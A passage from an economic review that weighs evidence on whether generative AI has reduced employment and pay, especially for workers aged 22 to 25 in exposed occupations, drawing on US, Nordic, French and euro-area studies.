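The net loss is about 192,000 jobs a year, or about 0.13% of the roughly 145 million workers in Manning and Aguirre's study of US occupations. A loss that small would barely show in the totals that Juneau and Davis used.

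Peng inferred these jobs from a regression rather than counting them directly. The regression combined exposure scores with the IMF's measure of how far AI complements each occupation. This method could overstate AI's effect if exposed occupations weakened for some other reason. Goldman's economists also said the true effect was probably smaller, partly because their estimate does not fully include hiring to build data centres and power systems.

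In his August report, Juneau counted 95,000 new jobs in non-residential construction and 32,000 in AI-related manufacturing so far in 2026, together about a quarter of all new private-sector jobs. If his data ran to July, that is about 18,000 a month, slightly more than Goldman's estimate of net monthly job losses, but not all of the construction was for AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

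The 19% employment shortfall among young people mentioned earlier comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). The study uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees a month up to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups using the Eloundou exposure scores.

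The data showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 4% in the group most exposed to AI, not far below the 6% for the whole sample. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

If both sets of occupations had employed 100 young people in November 2022, the exposed set would have employed 89 by June 2026 and the less exposed set 110. The exposed set would then be 21 people, or 19%, below the 110 it needed to keep pace. Only about half of that shortfall, 11 people, is a fall in employment. The other 10 are growth that occurred only in the less exposed set.

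By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change among them barely affects the total. The Stanford results are therefore compatible with the bank's.

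The shortfall comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from workers leaving or losing jobs faster, so a count of layoffs would miss almost all of it. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. There may be exceptions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

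The researchers also used records of Claude use to separate occupations where AI mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly augments workers. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automation. Occupations where people mainly used AI as an aid showed no such decline, and for workers over 40, this use was associated with slightly faster growth. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern, so it is some of the study's better evidence that AI plays a part.

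Government records show a similar pattern. A US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), compared industries within each state over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of industries and stayed stable in less exposed ones. These results are a valuable check because they don't depend on who buys ADP's services. However, the paper ranks exposure by industry, so it treats a young accountant and a young cleaner at the same firm alike.

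Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but this rate can recover even if employment doesn't, because it is the number of people hired divided by the number employed. An industry that employs 500 young people and hires 100 a year has a rate of 20%. If it later employs 440 and hires 88, the rate is 20% again, although it has 60 fewer young workers.

### How far the Stanford result applies to the whole country

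Compared with American employers overall, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample of ADP clients has too many large firms and manufacturers and too few shops and restaurants. It also includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, although the results are similar without that restriction.

The researchers compared their ADP data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In the ADP data, growth in young people's employment between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

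The two sources give similar results for white-collar industries. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. The sources differ most on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. The 19% figure therefore describes ADP's clients fairly well, and perhaps offices in business services, but the national figure is probably smaller.

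Unemployment figures show even less sign of an effect. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 had not risen significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they also counted people who wanted a job but had not recently looked for one.

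There could still be a shortage of openings in exposed occupations, because a graduate who fails to become an analyst and works in a restaurant counts as employed. But this limits the harm that anyone can plausibly attribute to AI so far. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) of the Dallas Fed reached a similar view in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and thought the effect on the overall unemployment rate had been small.

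### Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

Young graduates were struggling in the job market for reasons that may have little to do with AI. In December 2025, unemployment was 5.6% among recent US graduates and 4.2% overall, according to New York Fed figures in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Before the pandemic, graduates nearly always had the lower rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how much lower employment growth was for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

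| Difference between occupations taken into account | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms often hire less when borrowing costs more. Iscenko and Curto Millet raised this objection to the Stanford results in *Looking for the Ladder*, a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US think tank. In the table, interest rates make almost no difference. Some of the occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction jobs, have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how the 2022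 increases affected offices. Tucker estimates a larger effect, which could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. Interest rates could not explain how abruptly hiring dropped after ChatGPT's release.

Juneau also suggested overhiring, which is harder to dismiss. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed ones, and was up about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The fall had erased the earlier rise by November 2022, when a simple correction should have ended, but it continued for another 17 points over more than three years. Overhiring is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the earlier swings make it difficult to know what would have happened without AI.

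Remote work could hurt beginners if they learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. The jobs best suited to remote work are often also the most exposed to AI, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Using job advertisements and online professional profiles, Lambert and Schindler concluded that remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect on junior hiring. Remote work explains little of the apparent effect in the ADP data. Fairlie and Wu found some link between remote work and graduate unemployment in 2026, so it remains unclear how much remote work matters.

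Comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, a bigger change than any other adjustment makes. If the pandemic disrupted schooling and left recent graduates less prepared, or demand for graduates weakened for some other reason unrelated to AI, the smaller gap is the better estimate of AI's effect. But generative AI may compete with young graduates because it is good at what people learn from textbooks. If so, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a plausible range. They also found a clear gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which poor preparation at university could not explain.

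American employers have also been hiring fewer people overall. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, names this as a major cause of young graduates' difficulties. When firms do little hiring or firing, people with jobs are fairly safe, but those looking for their first one suffer. Bank of America's economists partly blamed uncertainty over trade policy but thought AI might also be a factor, according to the Thai news site RYT9's *BofA เผย AI ยังไม่ทำลายงานวงกว้าง แม้กระทบการจ้างงานแรงงานอายุน้อย* (2026).

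A general slowdown explains why beginners are struggling, but it doesn't explain as well why the difficulty is concentrated in the occupations most exposed to AI. AI probably accounts for some of the shortfall, but none of these studies can measure how much.

### Pay

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, their pay would probably weaken along with their employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries grew at similar rates in more and less exposed occupations, for workers of all ages. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs. Salaries also tend to adjust slowly, so an effect on pay may come later.

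Davis found that average weekly pay had risen by 8.5% since late 2022 in the most exposed tenth of sectors, compared with 7.5% nationally, before adjusting for inflation. In computer systems design it had risen by 16.7%, even though employment had fallen. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. For example, a team of five juniors on $60,000 and five senior staff on $120,000 has an average pay of $90,000. If two juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $97,500, an increase of about 8%.

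Davis found no relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth across 205 occupations. He then compared the pay of experienced workers and beginners in each occupation. Experienced workers typically earn 40% more, but the gap exceeds 100% for lawyers and credit analysts and is under 10% for fast-food cooks and ticket agents. Higher exposure went with wage growth about 0.3 percentage points a year lower in occupations where experience brings no extra pay, and about 0.2 points higher where it brings a great deal. These differences are small, but they fit the idea that AI can supply textbook knowledge more easily than the judgement people gain on the job.

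*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) found a similar pattern in data on individual workers. In exposed occupations, each extra year of schooling added about half a per cent less to pay than before. An extra year of experience added more to pay than before for workers with three years' experience, but slightly less for those with 25. Overall, exposed workers with 16 years of schooling, roughly a bachelor's degree, earned about 3% less than they otherwise would have. These estimates exclude computer and mathematical occupations, so they do not just reflect a slump among programmers. However, with one alternative measure of exposure, the change in the value of schooling was close to zero.

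Apollo reported a much larger effect in July 2026 in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, identifying the highly exposed ones from records of Claude use. They reported a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in those occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. They concluded that firms were taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

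The phrase "decline in real wage growth" is ambiguous, but Edlich and Slok seem to mean that pay is about 6.7% lower than it would have been, not that a 2% annual raise shrank to 1.87%. They estimate the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which would be 6.7% of a salary of about $72,000.

An effect of that size should appear in other data, but Davis found no general relationship and the ADP records show little difference in base pay. Apollo's results for particular groups are even harder to accept. Edlich and Slok estimated a 24.3% decline for service workers and found no significant effect for top earners, although professionals are among the heaviest users of AI. They acknowledge that chat records tend to count general activities such as editing and programming rather than workers' purposes, so the records may assign some use to the wrong occupations.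 The payroll data and the Dallas Fed's analysis deserve more weight until someone reproduces Apollo's result with other data.

Goldman found that exposure to replacement by AI widens the pay gap between beginners and experienced workers by about 3.3 percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. Davis and *Practice Makes Perfect* found effects in the same direction. The most consistent finding on pay is that experience has become more valuable in exposed work, while the average effect on wages is uncertain and probably small.

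### Evidence from other countries

Employers in Norway and Sweden report every job to the government each month, so researchers there do not depend on data from one payroll company's clients. *Same Storm, Different Boats*, by Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, compared young people's employment in jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same Swedish employers. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, by Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), covered Norway's whole private sector up to February 2026. A second Norwegian study, by Facius and Iacono, covered the period up to March 2025, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* (2026).

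Danish researchers Humlum and Vestergaard studied actual use of AI instead of exposure to it. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records. They later extended the work in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied hiring and departures in France in *Generative AI*, a study for the country's central bank.

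| Country and study | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Lodefalk and colleagues | Ages 22–25 in more and less exposed jobs at the same employer | 5.5% relative fall in employment by early 2025 | The groups were already on slightly different paths before ChatGPT |
| Norway, Hernæs and Kostøl | Ages 21–30 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations | No detectable difference | Broad age group and uneven trends before ChatGPT |
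| Norway, Facius and Iacono | Ages 22–25 in occupations with high and low exposure | Small decline, not statistically significant | Data end in March 2025 |
| Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard | Workers and workplaces that use chatbots and those that do not | No effect on pay or hours | Would miss effects that spread to non-users |
| France, Bergeaud and colleagues | Young people's permanent hires in more and less exposed occupations | Larger fall in exposed occupations | Many exposed jobs also suit remote work |

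Differences in age groups probably explain some of the disagreement. The ADP data show a much smaller gap for workers aged 26 to 30 than for those aged 22 to 25, so a decline among the youngest could be missed in a Norwegian group aged 21 to 30. But Facius and Iacono used the narrower group and still found nothing conclusive, and Finnish researchers who copied the Stanford method found no effect.

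Norwegian data also show the risk of judging all exposed occupations by software developers. Employment of developers aged 21 to 30 fell rapidly after ChatGPT's release, much as in the United States. When Hernæs and Kostøl ranked all occupations by exposure, the decline disappeared, because the most exposed fifth also includes office clerks, sales representatives and policy officials. Total employment grew by 0.1% in that fifth and by 0.3% in the least exposed. When they instead ranked occupations by how much people use Claude to automate the work, young workers in the top group appeared to be worse off, but the difference was not statistically significant.

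The Swedish study examines job advertisements and employment separately. Advertisements began to fall when the central bank raised interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT, and Lodefalk and colleagues attribute the fall to monetary policy. The shift away from young workers came later and sped up over time, while employment of people over 50 in exposed occupations rose by 1.3%. Anyone tracking AI's effects through advertisements alone would therefore mistake an effect of interest rates for an effect of AI and miss the change in who gets hired.

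The Danish results are the strongest evidence against blaming AI. Most employers in the exposed occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported new tasks and higher productivity. But Hernæs and Kostøl note that Humlum and Vestergaard's data rule out effects on pay or employment above 2%. Early-career employment did decline in Denmark, as it did in the United States, but not because workplaces adopted AI. However, comparing users with non-users would miss any cuts a company made to junior hiring because it expected AI to do the work soon, or because a competitor had become more efficient. The surveys also predate most of the recent progress in AI agents.

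Bergeaud and colleagues' French results resemble the American ones. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 75,000 a year, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, and junior hires in office occupations are down 28%, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026). But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

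In the euro area as a whole, the economy explains most of the weakness in employment among young workers. In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, an article for the European Central Bank, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) compared employment of people aged 15 to 24 with what economic growth would normally produce. Overall, it was broadly in line with the business cycle, after unusually strong hiring in 2022 and 2023. The main exception was information and communication technology, where the number of young workers fell by 18.6% between early 2023 and early 2026, more than the sector's growth would predict. Chaloupka and Dias da Silva say they cannot yet attribute this to AI or remote work based on the evidence.

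Hernæs and Kostøl also summarise British research that found a small negative effect, concentrated in junior and well-paid jobs. They also describe a study of 39 countries that found job postings fell as AI exposure rose. The detailed employment studies all come from rich countries, but most of the 838 million exposed jobs are in middle-income countries.

### How far businesses have adopted AI

The effects may be small partly because many employers still make little use of AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

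Adoption figures vary as much as exposure figures, and for similar reasons. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms, reported by Genre and Parpais, two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees said in early 2026 that they used generative AI, mostly in support functions. The survey leaves out the smallest businesses, so it does not show that French firms are far ahead of American ones. A firm can also count as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot. In Norway, 35% of workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with an average of 15% in the European Union.

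If AI is reducing entry-level hiring, the effect should be larger where people use it more, and within the United States it is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the workforce. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen by about 19% in the states with the most use, and it had fallen least in the states with the least use. But states with high Claude use also tend to have large technology industries, which were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The pattern also does not hold in Norway, which has some of the highest AI use in Europe but no clear effect on young workers.

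French firms surveyed by Genre and Parpais reported limited gains from AI so far, but expected it to raise productivity and moderately reduce employment over the next three years. They did not expect to cut their prices much, which would weaken the bank's argument that cheaper goods and services will create jobs.
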